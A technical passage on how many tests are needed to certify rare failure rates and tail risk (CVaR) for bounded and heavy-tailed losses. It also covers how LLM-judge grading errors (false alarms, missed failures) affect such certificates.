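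The estimate is also too low on average. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that the average shortfall is never negative and is at most of order B/√(nα). The shortfall arises because the formula takes a minimum over t, and the best t for a sample fits that sample slightly too well. If nα = 1, the estimate is the largest observed loss. For a system with failure rate α/2, it equals B in 39% of campaigns and zero in the rest, so its average is 0.39B, while the true CVaR is 0.5B. The estimate therefore needs an allowance for error before it can serve as a certificate.

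The constants determine how large the allowance must be in practice. If α is one in a million and the true failure rate is α/2, the estimated CVaR has a standard deviation of B/√(2nα). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and setting that distance to 0.1B gives nα = 192. The tester therefore needs about 190 million tests, which produce about 96 failures. If the true failure rate is close to α, the number of failures varies more, and the tester needs about 380 million tests for an interval of the same width.

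The general lower bound gives only 40 million tests for this accuracy and confidence, but its constant is not the best possible. The optimal rule, a cut-off on the number of failures, needs about 130 million tests to distinguish failure rates of 0.4α and 0.6α with both error probabilities at 5%. For rates of 0.8α and α, it needs about 240 million, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.1B for all losses between 0 and B with appreciably fewer tests.

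### Certifying a limit from a clean test

Certification can be cheaper than estimation because the tester needs only an upper bound, and a nearly flawless system has very little variation to average out. Suppose every test gives zero loss, and the tester wants to certify that CVaR is at most ε. Setting t = 0 in the minimisation formula shows that CVaR is at most E[L]/α, which is at most P(L > 0) × B/α. It is therefore enough to certify that a positive loss has probability at most αε/B, and by the clean-test bound this requires

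n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ( −ln(1 − αε/B) ), or about B ln(1/δ) / (αε).

The same number is also necessary, because a system that loses B slightly more often than αε/B has a CVaR just above ε. So certifying CVaR from clean tests is the same problem as certifying a failure rate, with the allowed rate reduced from α to αε/B.

For α = 0.000001 and ε = 0.1B, the allowed rate is one in ten million, so the tester needs about 30 million clean tests for 95% confidence and 46 million for 99%. For the same α and 95% confidence, the table compares this number of tests with the numbers needed to estimate a CVaR of B/2 and an ordinary average of B/2 for a system whose losses are 0 or B.

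| ε | Tests to estimate an average to within ε | Clean tests to certify CVaR ≤ ε | Tests to estimate CVaR to within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2B | 24 | 15 million | 48 million |
| 0.1B | 96 | 30 million | 190 million |
| 0.05B | 384 | 60 million | 770 million |
| 0.01B | 9,600 | 300 million | 19 billion |

Halving ε doubles the number of clean tests needed but quadruples the number of tests needed for an estimate. Both rates come from one lower bound that depends on the true CVaR, R. The two-point argument with failure rates αR/B and α(R+ε)/B gives a bound of order BR/(αε²), which is of order B²/(αε²) when R is B/2 and of order B/(αε) when R is about as small as ε.

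The smaller sample requirement is therefore enough only for a system that is much better than the limit. If the limit is 0.1B and the true CVaR is 0.05B, the minimal clean test of 30 million samples certifies the system only 22% of the time, as in the corresponding case for failure rates. To certify it 95% of the time, the tester needs the plan that allows 22 failures, which takes about 314 million samples.

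Real systems rarely have a loss of exactly zero in every test. A tester can allow for small losses by using the largest observed loss, M, in place of zero. With probability at least 1−δ, the chance of a loss above M is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the Wilks argument for loss quantiles. Setting t = M in the minimisation formula then gives the certificate

CVaR ≤ M + (B − M)(1 − δ^(1/n)) / α.

If 30 million tests produce no loss above 0.02B, the certified limit is 0.02B + 0.98B × 0.1, or 0.118B. With only three million tests, the smallest number that allows a failure-rate certificate, the factor multiplying B − M is 1, so the certified limit is B whatever the results.

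A single loss of B makes this certificate useless, because M is then B. Counting the positive losses gives a better limit in that case. After one positive loss in 30 million tests, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a positive loss is 4.74 divided by 30 million, and the limit on CVaR is 0.158B. But counting works badly if most tests have small positive losses. The tester must choose between the two rules before seeing the data, or divide δ between them.

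All these figures depend on B as well as α. If the largest possible loss is a billion dollars and the tester wants to certify a CVaR of a million dollars, ε/B is one in a thousand, and the clean test needs three billion samples. Setting B too high also increases the number of samples required. Doubling B doubles the number needed for the clean test and quadruples the number needed for a given absolute accuracy.

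### Choosing among several candidates

Instead of one finished system, a developer may have M candidates, such as successive versions of a program, and want the one with the lowest CVaR. (From here on, M is the number of candidates, not a loss.) The developer can run all of them on the same n situations, but comparing them takes more data than estimating the CVaR of one, because the luckiest of many poor candidates can look better than a good one. If the estimation errors are roughly normal and independent, the luckiest of 1,000 candidates looks better than it is by more than three standard deviations.

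When losses lie between 0 and B, choosing one of M candidates whose average loss is within ε of the best takes on the order of B² log M/ε² samples in the worst case. Mansouri transfers this result to CVaR by placing the ordinary problem in the tail. He takes any learning problem with losses in this range, keeps those losses in a random fraction α of cases, and sets every candidate's loss to zero in the rest.

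The CVaR of a candidate in the new problem equals its average loss in the old one. At t = 0, the minimisation formula gives αE[a]/α = E[a]. At any positive t, it gives t + E[(a − t)+], which is the average of max(a, t) and so is at least E[a]. Negative values of t do not give a smaller value either. Choosing the candidate with the lowest CVaR therefore amounts to choosing the one with the lowest average, except that only about nα of the n samples are informative.

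This lets a developer use any CVaR method to solve the ordinary problem. The developer marks each of n empty slots as active with probability α, puts ordinary examples in the active slots, fills the others with zero losses and runs the CVaR method. This takes about nα ordinary examples, and the probability of needing more than 4nα shrinks exponentially in nα. If the CVaR method could succeed with far fewer than B² log M/(αε²) samples, the developer could solve the ordinary problem with far fewer than B² log M/ε² examples, which the known lower bound rules out. Mansouri proves that choosing the candidate with the lowest CVaR on the sample attains the same rate, so the log M factor is necessary and sufficient, up to constants.

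A similar factor appears in clean tests. Suppose 1,000 versions each have a CVaR slightly above 0.1B, and each is tested on its own 30 million samples. About 50 will pass. To keep the probability of certifying any bad version at 5%, the developer can allow each version an error probability of 0.05/1,000. This raises the multiplier from ln 20 = 3.00 to ln 20,000 = 9.90, so each version needs 99 million clean samples.

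Adding candidates increases the required sample size much less than reducing α does. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log M, whereas dividing α by a thousand multiplies the whole sample size by a thousand.

### Why published bounds disagree about α

Several papers state sample sizes that do not scale as 1/α. The table lists how the number of samples grows as α shrinks, with the accuracy ε and other quantities held fixed.

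| Work | Task | Growth stated |
|---|---|---|
| Mansouri | Estimating CVaR, or choosing among M candidates | 1/α, upper and lower bounds |
| *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* | Minimising CVaR over a continuous range of decisions | 1/α, upper and lower bounds |
| *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* | Repeated choice among uncertain rewards | 1/α, lower bound |
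| *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* | Estimating CVaR | 1/α², upper and lower bounds |
| *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* | Decisions over many steps, with CVaR applied at each | 1/α², upper and lower bounds |
| Thoppe and colleagues | Estimating the CVaR of a cost that accumulates over time | no α in the headline lower bound |

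The results for optimisation and repeated choice agree with the two-point argument. In the repeated-choice problem, an agent chooses among A options in each of K rounds. The proof in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* changes the probability of a bad outcome from α to α − ε for one option, which changes that option's CVaR by ε/α. The divergence is at most 2ε²/α. The agent's total loss compared with always taking the best option is then at least of order √(AK/α). To reduce the average of this loss per round to a fixed level, the agent needs a number of rounds proportional to A/α.

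For optimisation, an older method applies standard gradient steps directly to the minimisation formula and needs a number of samples proportional to 1/α². The formula divides the overshoot by α, so the gradients can be correspondingly large. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* reduces the number of samples to 1/α, apart from logarithmic factors, by computing CVaR within small batches of data, so the extra factor came from the older method. The same thing happens in one of Mansouri's results, an upper bound for convex learning that relies on a general-purpose theorem. Its sampling term also grows as 1/α², and he suggests that a sharper argument could replace it.

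A lower bound of 1/α² is a stronger claim, because it applies to every method. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* allows the data to come from a different decision rule than the one being assessed. When the two rules are the same, its theorem states that the worst-case error of any CVaR estimate is at least cB/(α√n), where c is a universal constant. This cannot be right for small α, because with n fixed the bound eventually exceeds B as α shrinks, but a method that always answers B/2 is never wrong by more than B/2.

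The paper correctly bounds the divergence by 4a² for failure rates near one half, where a is the difference between the rates, but it mistakenly uses the same bound for a failure rate of α. For small a, the divergence is close to a²/(2α(1−α)), which is greater than 4a² when α is below about 0.15. At α = one in a million, it is about 500,000a².

A system that fails once in a million cases will fail about 125,000 times in 125 billion tests, so it is easy to distinguish from one that never fails. Yet the limit of 4a² gives a total divergence of 0.5 over those tests, which would make the two systems hard to distinguish. With the correct divergence, the paper's construction gives the same B/√(nα) as Mansouri's. The original theorem holds if c may depend on α, but then it does not determine how the error grows as α shrinks.

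The paper's upper bound is valid but loose. It estimates the whole distribution of losses to within a uniform error, then multiplies that error by B/α to get the error in CVaR. A uniform error has to cover the middle of the distribution, where the estimated probabilities vary most, so it greatly overstates the error in the tail. With the standard uniform bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, guaranteeing accuracy of 0.1B with 95% confidence at α = 10⁻⁶ would take about 180 trillion tests, roughly a million times the 190 million found above.

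*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* studies a different problem, in which CVaR is applied at every step of a long decision process. This repetition can increase the exponent. If an agent reaches each successive state only with probability α, it reaches the last of H states with probability α^(H−1), yet the repeated CVaR may give that state full weight. Exponents such as H−1 can therefore arise when agents have to reach the states by themselves. But this paper assumes a simulator that can start from any state, so the agent does not have to wait for rare transitions.

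With such a simulator, the one-step result seems to be enough for a rate of 1/α. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each further step counts for γ times the one before, so that total values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). For each state and action, n simulated transitions give the CVaR of the true value of the next state to within order 1/((1−γ)√(nα)), by Mansouri's inequality and apart from logarithmic factors. Discounting limits the accumulated error to 1/(1−γ) times the one-step error. An accuracy of ε therefore needs n of order

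1 / ( (1−γ)⁴ αε² )

for each state and action. Finding a good policy, as opposed to estimating values, adds further factors of 1/(1−γ) but none of 1/α. For a fixed γ, this upper bound is below any constant multiple of 1/(α²ε²) once α is small enough. The paper describes 1/α² as the correct dependence for CVaR, and that claim and this calculation cannot both hold for a fixed γ and arbitrarily small α.

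Thoppe and colleagues prove that estimating the mean, VaR or CVaR of an accumulated cost to within ε requires on the order of 1/ε² samples. One of their proofs uses a process with a single state and normally distributed costs, where raising the mean raises VaR and CVaR by the same amount at every tail level α. Estimating CVaR is therefore at least as hard as estimating the mean, which is why α does not appear in the bound. The bound holds for every α, but it does not depend on how rare the tail is, and for small α it is far below the number of samples needed when losses are bounded.

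Their other lower bound, which uses a process with two states, does contain the tail fraction. With α as the fraction of worst outcomes, the probability of missing by ε or more is at least

exp( −nε² ln(1/(1−α)) ln(1/γ) )

on some process, where γ is again the discount factor. For small α, ln(1/(1−α)) is almost equal to α, so the number of samples needed for a given confidence is proportional to 1/(αε²). The agreement with the rate for bounded losses is only partial, because the costs in this construction grow without limit as ε shrinks, and no fixed B covers them all.

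## Certifying CVaR when losses can be arbitrarily large

Many losses have no obvious maximum. A lawsuit or a market crash can cost more than any earlier one, and a loss bound B high enough to be safe may make the sample sizes required for bounded losses impractically large. But a tester who drops B without making another assumption in its place cannot certify CVaR from test data at all.

### Why some restriction is necessary

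Let U be the upper bound on CVaR that a method computes from n losses. Take any system, even one whose loss is always zero, and suppose that U is finite with probability greater than δ. Then, for some number K, U is at most K with probability greater than δ.

We can alter the system so that it produces a loss x with a tiny probability p and otherwise behaves as before. If losses are never negative, the altered system's CVaR is at least px/α, so every bound up to K is wrong when x is above αK/p. As in the argument for quantile bounds, the method then returns a wrong bound with probability at least (1−p)^n times the probability that it returns a bound of at most K for the original system. This product is greater than δ for small enough p, so the method is not valid. Every valid method must therefore return infinity with probability at least 1−δ, for every system and every n.

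Bahadur and Savage proved the corresponding result for the ordinary mean in 1956. The CVaR limit is much more severe than the limit on quantile bounds, where the altered cases needed a probability above α, so about 3/α tests were enough to reveal them. Here the probability p can be arbitrarily small, because a larger loss x compensates for it. Suppose α is one in a million and the tester runs a billion tests. Adding a loss of a trillion dollars with probability 10⁻¹² leaves the data unchanged in 99.9% of campaigns, but raises the CVaR to at least a million dollars.

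The impossibility applies only to upper bounds, so without a restriction on losses, a tester can prove that a system's CVaR is too high but not that it is acceptable. If the tests show with 95% confidence that a loss of x or more has probability at least α, then CVaR is at least x with the same confidence, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

### What a moment condition allows

When losses have no upper bound B, the usual assumption is that the average of L^(1+λ) is at most a known value M, for some positive λ. Here M no longer stands for the number of candidates. When λ = 1, the root-mean-square loss is at most √M. A smaller λ makes the assumption weaker and allows heavier tails.

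The condition limits CVaR even before any tests. The worst α fraction of outcomes can contribute at most M to the average of L^(1+λ), so within that fraction L^(1+λ) averages at most M/α. The average loss there is therefore at most

(M/α)^(1/(1+λ)),

a limit that *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* also derives. A system that loses exactly this amount with probability α, and otherwise nothing, reaches it.

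To see what clean tests can add, consider again a system that loses x with probability p and otherwise nothing. The largest loss that the condition allows is x = (M/p)^(1/(1+λ)). For p up to α, the CVaR is px/α, which is

M^(1/(1+λ)) p^(λ/(1+λ)) / α.

If the failure rate p is 1/n, the system passes all n tests about 37% of the time, and its CVaR is M^(1/(1+λ)) n^(−λ/(1+λ)) / α. No method can reliably rule out a CVaR of this size from n tests. For confidence 1−δ, the relevant p is about ln(1/δ)/n, the highest failure rate that n passed tests cannot rule out.

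Clean tests also suffice at this rate. They show that a positive loss has probability at most ln(1/δ)/n, and Hölder's inequality then limits the average loss to M^(1/(1+λ)) (ln(1/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)). Dividing by α gives an upper bound on CVaR that matches the hidden-loss system exactly. Certifying that CVaR is at most ε therefore takes

n ≈ ln(1/δ) × ( M^(1/(1+λ)) / (αε) )^((1+λ)/λ)

clean tests. With λ = 1, this is M ln(1/δ)/(αε)².

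Suppose a payment service knows that its root-mean-square loss per transaction is at most $10, so M is 100 square dollars. At α = one in a million, CVaR can be at most $10,000. To certify a CVaR of at most $1,000 with 95% confidence, the service needs about 300 million transactions without a loss. It needs this many because a system could lose $100,000 in one of every 100 million transactions on average. That system has a root-mean-square loss of exactly $10 and a CVaR of $1,000, and it has a 5% chance of completing 300 million transactions without a loss.

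If there were instead a known cap of $10,000 on any loss, the largest possible CVaR would be the same, but 30 million clean tests would be enough. Without the cap, ten times as many are needed because losses can be rarer and larger.

M is harder to obtain than to use. The data cannot supply it, because two distributions can be almost indistinguishable and yet have very different moments. In the example, a tester who estimated M from 300 million clean transactions would get zero, and multiplying by a safety factor would still give zero. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* suggests estimating the moment from observed losses and padding it generously, but acknowledges that justifying this would require further assumptions that are just as hard to check. It also notes that mathematical analysis can sometimes give M directly for simulations whose inputs have known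 distributions.

### One factor of 1/α or two

With a fixed limit ε and λ = 1, the required number of tests grows as 1/α², compared with 1/α for bounded losses. The extra factor of 1/α arises because, as α shrinks, the largest possible CVaR stays at B under a fixed loss bound but rises as (1/α)^(1/(1+λ)) under a fixed M, where a smaller tail can contain larger losses.

Let ρ be the limit ε as a fraction of the largest CVaR that the moment condition allows. Substituting ε = ρ(M/α)^(1/(1+λ)) into the sample size gives

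n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( α ρ^((1+λ)/λ) ),

with a single factor of 1/α for every λ. As λ grows, the exponent of ρ approaches 1 and the formula becomes ln(1/δ)/(αρ), the clean-test result for bounded losses.

For the payment service, if α falls from one in a million to one in ten million and the limit stays at $1,000, the number of clean tests needed rises a hundredfold, from 300 million to 30 billion. The largest possible CVaR also rises, from $10,000 to about $31,600. If the limit rises in proportion, to about $3,160, three billion tests are enough. Which comparison matters depends on the application. If a company has a fixed amount of capital to absorb losses, its limit is fixed in dollars, so the number of tests it needs grows as 1/α².

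Certifying a tight limit takes more clean tests when the moment condition is weaker. The table gives the number of clean tests required at α = 0.000001 and 95% confidence, where s = M^(1/(1+λ)).

| Restriction | Largest possible CVaR | Clean tests to certify a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 63,000s | 300 billion |
| λ = 0.5 | 10,000s | 3 billion |
| λ = 1 | 1,000s | 300 million |
| λ = 3 | 32s | 65 million |
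| no loss above s | s | 30 million |

At ρ = 1 the formula gives ln(1/δ)/α, the number of clean tests needed to certify a failure rate. When α is one in a million, even perfect results on fewer than about three million tests do not improve on the limit that the moment condition gives.

### When the tests contain losses

Real data are seldom free of losses, so a practical certificate starts from the CVaR of the sample and adds a margin for error. Mulumudi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most

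(2/α) M^(1/(1+λ)) ( ln(2/δ)/n )^(λ/(1+λ)).

Apart from constants, this is the clean-test rate. With a margin of $1,000, the payment service would need about 1.5 billion tests. That figure assumes the factor of 2, but the proof gives only an unspecified constant.

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) obtained the same rate earlier in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*. They assume a bounded moment and discard losses above a cut-off that rises slowly during the campaign. With λ = 1, the cut-off after n tests is √(Mn/ln(1/δ)). In the example, after 300 million tests it reaches $100,000, the size of the loss that those tests could miss. Their error bound contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution, so it gives a rate but cannot be used as a certificate. Their result also requires a continuous loss distribution with no gaps, a condition that Mulumudi and colleagues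 remove.

The lower bound in Mulumudi and colleagues concerns the choice among N candidates. For any selection rule there is a distribution on which the chosen candidate's CVaR exceeds the best by at least order

M^(1/(1+λ)) (log N / n)^(λ/(1+λ)) / α

on average. The proof confines all losses to a group of rare cases with total probability of order (log N)/n, and gives those losses the largest size that the moment condition allows. Each candidate fails in a different half of the rare cases. Finding the best candidate means learning which of these cases are slightly more common than the others, and n tests produce too few of them.

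The theorem requires n to be at least of order (log N)/α, because the construction works only if the rare cases fit inside the worst α fraction. This condition also keeps the bound from exceeding the largest possible CVaR. The rate M^(1/(1+λ)) n^(−λ/(1+λ))/α equals that maximum at n = 1/α and would exceed it for smaller n. For a single system, the hidden-loss argument gives the same rate without using candidates.

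The work is a preprint of February 2026 and shows signs of being unfinished (one proof still contains a reminder to add a citation). At least one of its theorems appears to be wrong as stated. It claims that the sample CVaR is also unlikely to be much too high, with the same logarithmic dependence on δ. Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, prove a result that contradicts this. (Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR.)

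The counterexample is a system with a large loss so rare that n tests will probably miss it. If the loss occurs once, it raises the sample CVaR far above the true value. Let σ be the standard deviation of the overshoot (L − VaR)+ divided by α, which sets the scale of the error in large samples. For a suitable distribution, the sample CVaR differs from the true CVaR by at least ησ with probability at least 1/(16nη²). If nη² is 100, this probability is at least 1 in 1,600, whereas the preprint's bound for λ = 1 would make it less than 1 in 10 billion.

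Large errors are unlikely to cause a false certificate. That would require an estimate that is too low, and a sample average of non-negative losses has only an exponentially small probability of falling far below its true value, because M limits how much the average misses. An estimate that is too high leads the tester to reject a good system, and it can also distort the choice between candidates. Separately, Mulumudi and colleagues show that, for some heavy-tailed distributions, adding or removing one test result reverses the order of two candidates with probability at least of order n^(−λ)/(log n)².

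### Estimating a quantile in loss units

Bounding a loss quantile requires no moment condition, since the Wilks bound is valid however heavy the tail is. That guarantee limits the probability of a loss beyond the bound, but ensuring that the bound is within, say, $100 of the VaR requires a different condition.

Suppose a system loses $100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its VaR is zero if p is at most α, and $100 if p is any higher. To estimate the VaR to within $50, a tester must decide whether p exceeds α. Since p can be arbitrarily close to α, no fixed number of tests is enough for all such systems. The Wilks bound avoids this difficulty because it may return $100 in either case.

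The problem disappears if the loss distribution has a positive density f near the VaR. The fraction of n test results above the true VaR has variance α(1−α)/n. Near the VaR, a change of a in the loss limit changes the exceedance probability by about fa, so an error in the fraction becomes an error 1/f times as large in the loss. The sample quantile therefore has variance of about

α(1−α) / (n f²)

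in large samples. The finite-sample bound that Prashanth and colleagues use likewise contains a constant that depends on the density near the VaR.

α affects this formula twice, once directly and once through f, which is usually small in the tail. A standard model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, for example with P(L > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. At α = one in a million, its VaR is 1,000 and f is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating the VaR to within 10% with 95% confidence then takes about 96 million tests, an effective tail sample of 96. More generally, if P(L > t) falls as t^(−a), the relative standard error is 1/(a√(nα)), so the number of tests needed for a fixed relative accuracy is again proportional to 1/α.

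However, the tester doesn't know f and must assume a lower bound on it to turn the estimate into a guarantee. The values Bartl and Eckstein tabulate show how much 1/f depends on the distribution. At α = 0.01, 1/f is 37.5 for a standard normal distribution and 500 for the Pareto distribution above. At α = 10⁻⁶, it is about 200,000 for the normal and 500 million for the Pareto.

### An estimator for heavy tails

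The slope 1/f also affects the estimation of CVaR, though less strongly. An error in the estimated VaR causes an error in CVaR of roughly the VaR error times the relative error in the fraction of losses beyond the VaR. These two factors are of order √(α/n)/f and 1/√(nα), so their product is of order 1/(nf). This is usually small compared with the main error, which shrinks only as 1/√n. But Bartl and Eckstein construct distributions for which σ is zero and this term is the whole error.

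Their main result is an estimator that avoids the large overestimates the sample CVaR can produce. It divides the data into blocks of about 11/η² tests and computes the CVaR of each block. It then computes the CVaR of the whole sample and, if this lies outside a central range of the block values, moves it to the nearest end of the range. A single enormous loss can distort only one block, so it hardly affects the range.

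If σ is finite, the estimator misses the true CVaR by more than

ησ + 10Dη²

with probability at most exp(−nη²/700), where D is the steepest slope of the loss quantile between tail levels α/2 and 2α. The dependence on η and n is the best possible up to constants. Whatever estimator is used, there is a distribution for which it errs by at least ησ/10 with probability at least exp(−nη²).

A simulation ran a million campaigns of 3,250 tests each, with a Pareto distribution and α = 0.1. The true CVaR was about 5.2. The ordinary sample CVaR had an error greater than 1 in 13,637 of the million campaigns, compared with 1,568 for the new estimator. The largest estimate was 98.98 for the ordinary sample CVaR and 7.83 for the new estimator.

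These campaigns had an effective tail sample of 325. At α = 10⁻⁶, the proven constants are too large to be useful. The theorem requires η to be below √α/6, and 95% confidence requires nη² of about 2,100, so n must exceed 75,000/α, or 75 billion tests. Bartl and Eckstein expect that better proofs would reduce the constants considerably. In a finance example with α = 0.01 and 250 observations, they conclude that purely nonparametric estimators must fail because the tail contains only two or three observations. They suggest adding assumptions about the shape of the tail, which introduces extreme value extrapolation.

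The theorem assumes no value for M, but it is consistent with the impossibility result because it bounds the error in units of σ, and a rare enormous loss raises σ along with CVaR. The tester does not know σ, so this guarantee alone is not enough to certify CVaR. A known ceiling M on the average squared loss makes certification possible, because σ is then at most √M/α. With that bound, the leading term again gives a sample size of order M ln(1/δ)/(αε)².

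### Bounds for a particular system

*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* derives bounds on the number of samples needed for a particular system, rather than for the worst case. The bounds apply to finding the option with the lowest CVaR among several, when the tester can choose which option to sample next after each result. The required number depends on the actual loss distributions, so an easy case needs fewer samples.

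By the same reasoning, certifying one system takes an average of at least about ln(1/δ)/d tests, where d is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the system's true distribution to any distribution in the class whose CVaR is above the limit. For the payment service with no losses, the nearest unacceptable system loses $100,000 once in 100 million transactions. The divergence is 10⁻⁸, which gives the same 300 million tests as before.

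This also shows why a bound for a particular system still needs a moment condition. The true distribution is fixed, but the alternatives come from the whole class. If the class contains every distribution, adding a rare enough and large enough loss to the true distribution always produces an unacceptable one at an arbitrarily small divergence. Then d is zero, and the paper concludes that any method that finds the lowest-CVaR option with probability 1−δ needs infinitely many samples on average. For VaR, an unacceptable system must exceed the limit with probability greater than α, so d stays positive for any system that exceeds it with probability below α, and the paper's method for VaR works without any restriction on losses.

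Under the moment condition, the same divergence yields a certificate. The upper limit is the largest CVaR of any distribution in the class whose divergence from the observed data is at most C/n, where C is about ln(1/δ) + 3 ln n. This limit remains valid even if the tester checks it after every test and stops at any time. The payment service would need about seven billion clean transactions to certify $1,000 this way, compared with 300 million in a fixed plan. In the paper's simulations, with three heavy-tailed distributions and α = 0.4, the average number of samples came close to the lower bound but was sensitive to the assumed value of M.

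## Grading errors, dependent tests and changing systems

The sample sizes so far assume perfect grading, independent tests, and an unchanging system that is used in the same situations as it was tested in. Dropping one of these assumptions can increase the number of tests needed by a few per cent or a thousandfold, and in some cases no number of tests is enough.

### False alarms

A grader can flag a harmless outcome, which is a false alarm, or pass a failure, which is a miss. Let f be the probability that it flags a harmless outcome and m the probability that it misses a failure. If the system fails at rate p, the grader flags outcomes at rate

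f + (1 − m − f)p.

Suppose first that the grader misses nothing. It flags a flawless system's outcomes at rate f, and those of a system with failure rate α at a rate of about f + α. When f is much larger than α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these rates is only about α²/(2f) per test. As in Wald's sequential problem, 5% error probabilities require a total divergence of at least 2.65, so the average number of tests is at least

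2.65 × 2f/α² = 5.3f/α².

For a false-alarm rate f = 0.001 and a failure rate α of one in a million, the lower bound is 5.3 billion tests, and a plan with a fixed number of tests needs about 10.8 billion. Three million tests would produce about 3,000 false alarms, give or take 55, so three real failures would not noticeably change the total.

A tester who counts every flag as a failure still gets a valid certificate, because false alarms only make the system look worse. But the certified limit cannot fall much below f. To go lower, the tester must subtract the expected false alarms, which requires an estimate of f. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate f and m from a small set of human-labelled outcomes. They replace the limit α with f + (1 − m − f)α, with a margin for the error in both estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the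 same two error rates to correct an estimated success rate, which would otherwise be biased.

At a tail level of one in a million, this calibration requires more labels than it saves. The tester must know f to within a fraction of α, and an estimate from k harmless outcomes has a variance of about f/k, so k must also be of order f/α². People would have to label billions of outcomes, when three million would be enough to certify the system directly. Feng and colleagues prove a condition under which the automatic grader helps. When failures are rare and the grader misses none, the condition reduces to f being smaller than the system's failure rate. This is easy to satisfy in their simulated example, where the limit is 25%. They also warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures.

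Three million tests are enough again if a person examines every flagged case and dismisses the false alarms, so that only confirmed failures count. With f = 0.001, the person has about 3,000 cases to examine. The review has to be very accurate, though. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand, three would remain on average, and a flawless system would pass only 5% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, the reviewer may wrongly confirm at most about one false alarm in 58,000. A second review makes this accuracy easier to reach, because only a handful of cases remain after the first and the tester can investigate those at length.

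### Measured error rates

Developers of AI systems now leave much of the grading to large language models, called LLM judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 such judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that process speech, includes a blind human check of its safety judge. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes from which they had removed a known fact.

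| Judge | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 safe responses (14%) | 3 of 186 unsafe responses (1.6%) |
| Rohlfs and colleagues, original judges | 3,978 in about 52,000 verdicts (7.6%) | 0 to 27% of severe synthetic cases, depending on the judge |
| Rohlfs and colleagues, revised judges | 45 in about 52,000 verdicts (0.09%) | none of 570 severe synthetic cases |
| Fox and colleagues, separate check of each fact | 2.7% of complete notes | 75% of notes with an omission |
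| Fox and colleagues, one optimised prompt | 6.2% of complete notes | 63% of notes with an omission |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate here is about 900 in a million. MagicSchool reached it by rewriting the grading instructions, choosing a model for each judge, and reporting a failure only if up to five repeated runs all agreed. On a synthetic benchmark of difficult cases, the share of flags that were genuine rose from 0.6% to 49%.

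That share depends on how common failures are. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates programs that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent program are correct. If one citation in a million were invented and the program's error rates stayed the same, roughly one flag in 100,000 would be correct.

False alarms may also be much more common when someone is trying to make a model misbehave. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs from such attacks that one judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of these (78%) as harmless.

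MagicSchool used a second LLM judge to re-examine 140,000 flags from 2.5 million evaluations, and it failed to corroborate 94% of them. But a second LLM judge is a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer, because the same audit of attacked models found that judges share mistakes. On outputs that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, while guessing would achieve 50%. The chance that two judges with f = 0.001 both flag a harmless outcome is one in a million only if their mistakes are independent.

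### Missed failures

Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they can produce a false certificate. If the grader misses each failure independently with probability m, it reports failures at rate α(1−m), and a clean test needs

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (α(1−m)).

A miss rate of 20% therefore raises the requirement from 3.0 to 3.7 million tests. The tester needs an upper limit on m, but a rough one will do. One MagicSchool judge caught all 12 of its severe cases, which shows only that it catches at least 73.5% of such cases. If the tester allows an error probability of 2.5% for this limit and another 2.5% for the clean test, five million tests are enough. For a judge that caught 79 out of 79, 3.9 million are enough.

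These calculations assume that the judge catches real failures as often as it catches the calibration cases. Rohlfs and colleagues deliberately made their synthetic failures unambiguous, so a subtle failure could be much harder to catch.

The clinical notes show a more serious problem, in which a grader regularly misses one type of failure. Fox and colleagues gave judges pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error, and recorded how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. The rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make detection good enough to use. Listing the facts in the consultation and checking each against the note improved detection somewhat, and the two methods in the table work this way. Neither method could catch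 an omission if another part of the note restated the missing fact.

A certificate should use the grader's miss rate for the type of failure it misses most often, since a system's failures may all be of that type. Suppose a grader catches 99% of false statements and 37% of omissions. On a calibration set with equal numbers of each, it catches 68%, which suggests that 4.4 million clean tests are enough. If the system's only failures are omissions, 8.1 million are needed. If the grader never detects some type of failure, a system that fails only in that way produces the same graded results as a flawless one, however many tests the tester runs, so the certificate covers only the types of failure that the grader can detect.

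Checking a random sample of the outcomes that the grader passed does not solve this. To show that failures make up less than α of them, a person would have to check about 3/α outcomes and find no failures, which amounts to grading the whole campaign by hand. For a similar reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not measure how many harmful outputs its first judge missed. Nearly all the unflagged outputs were harmless, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

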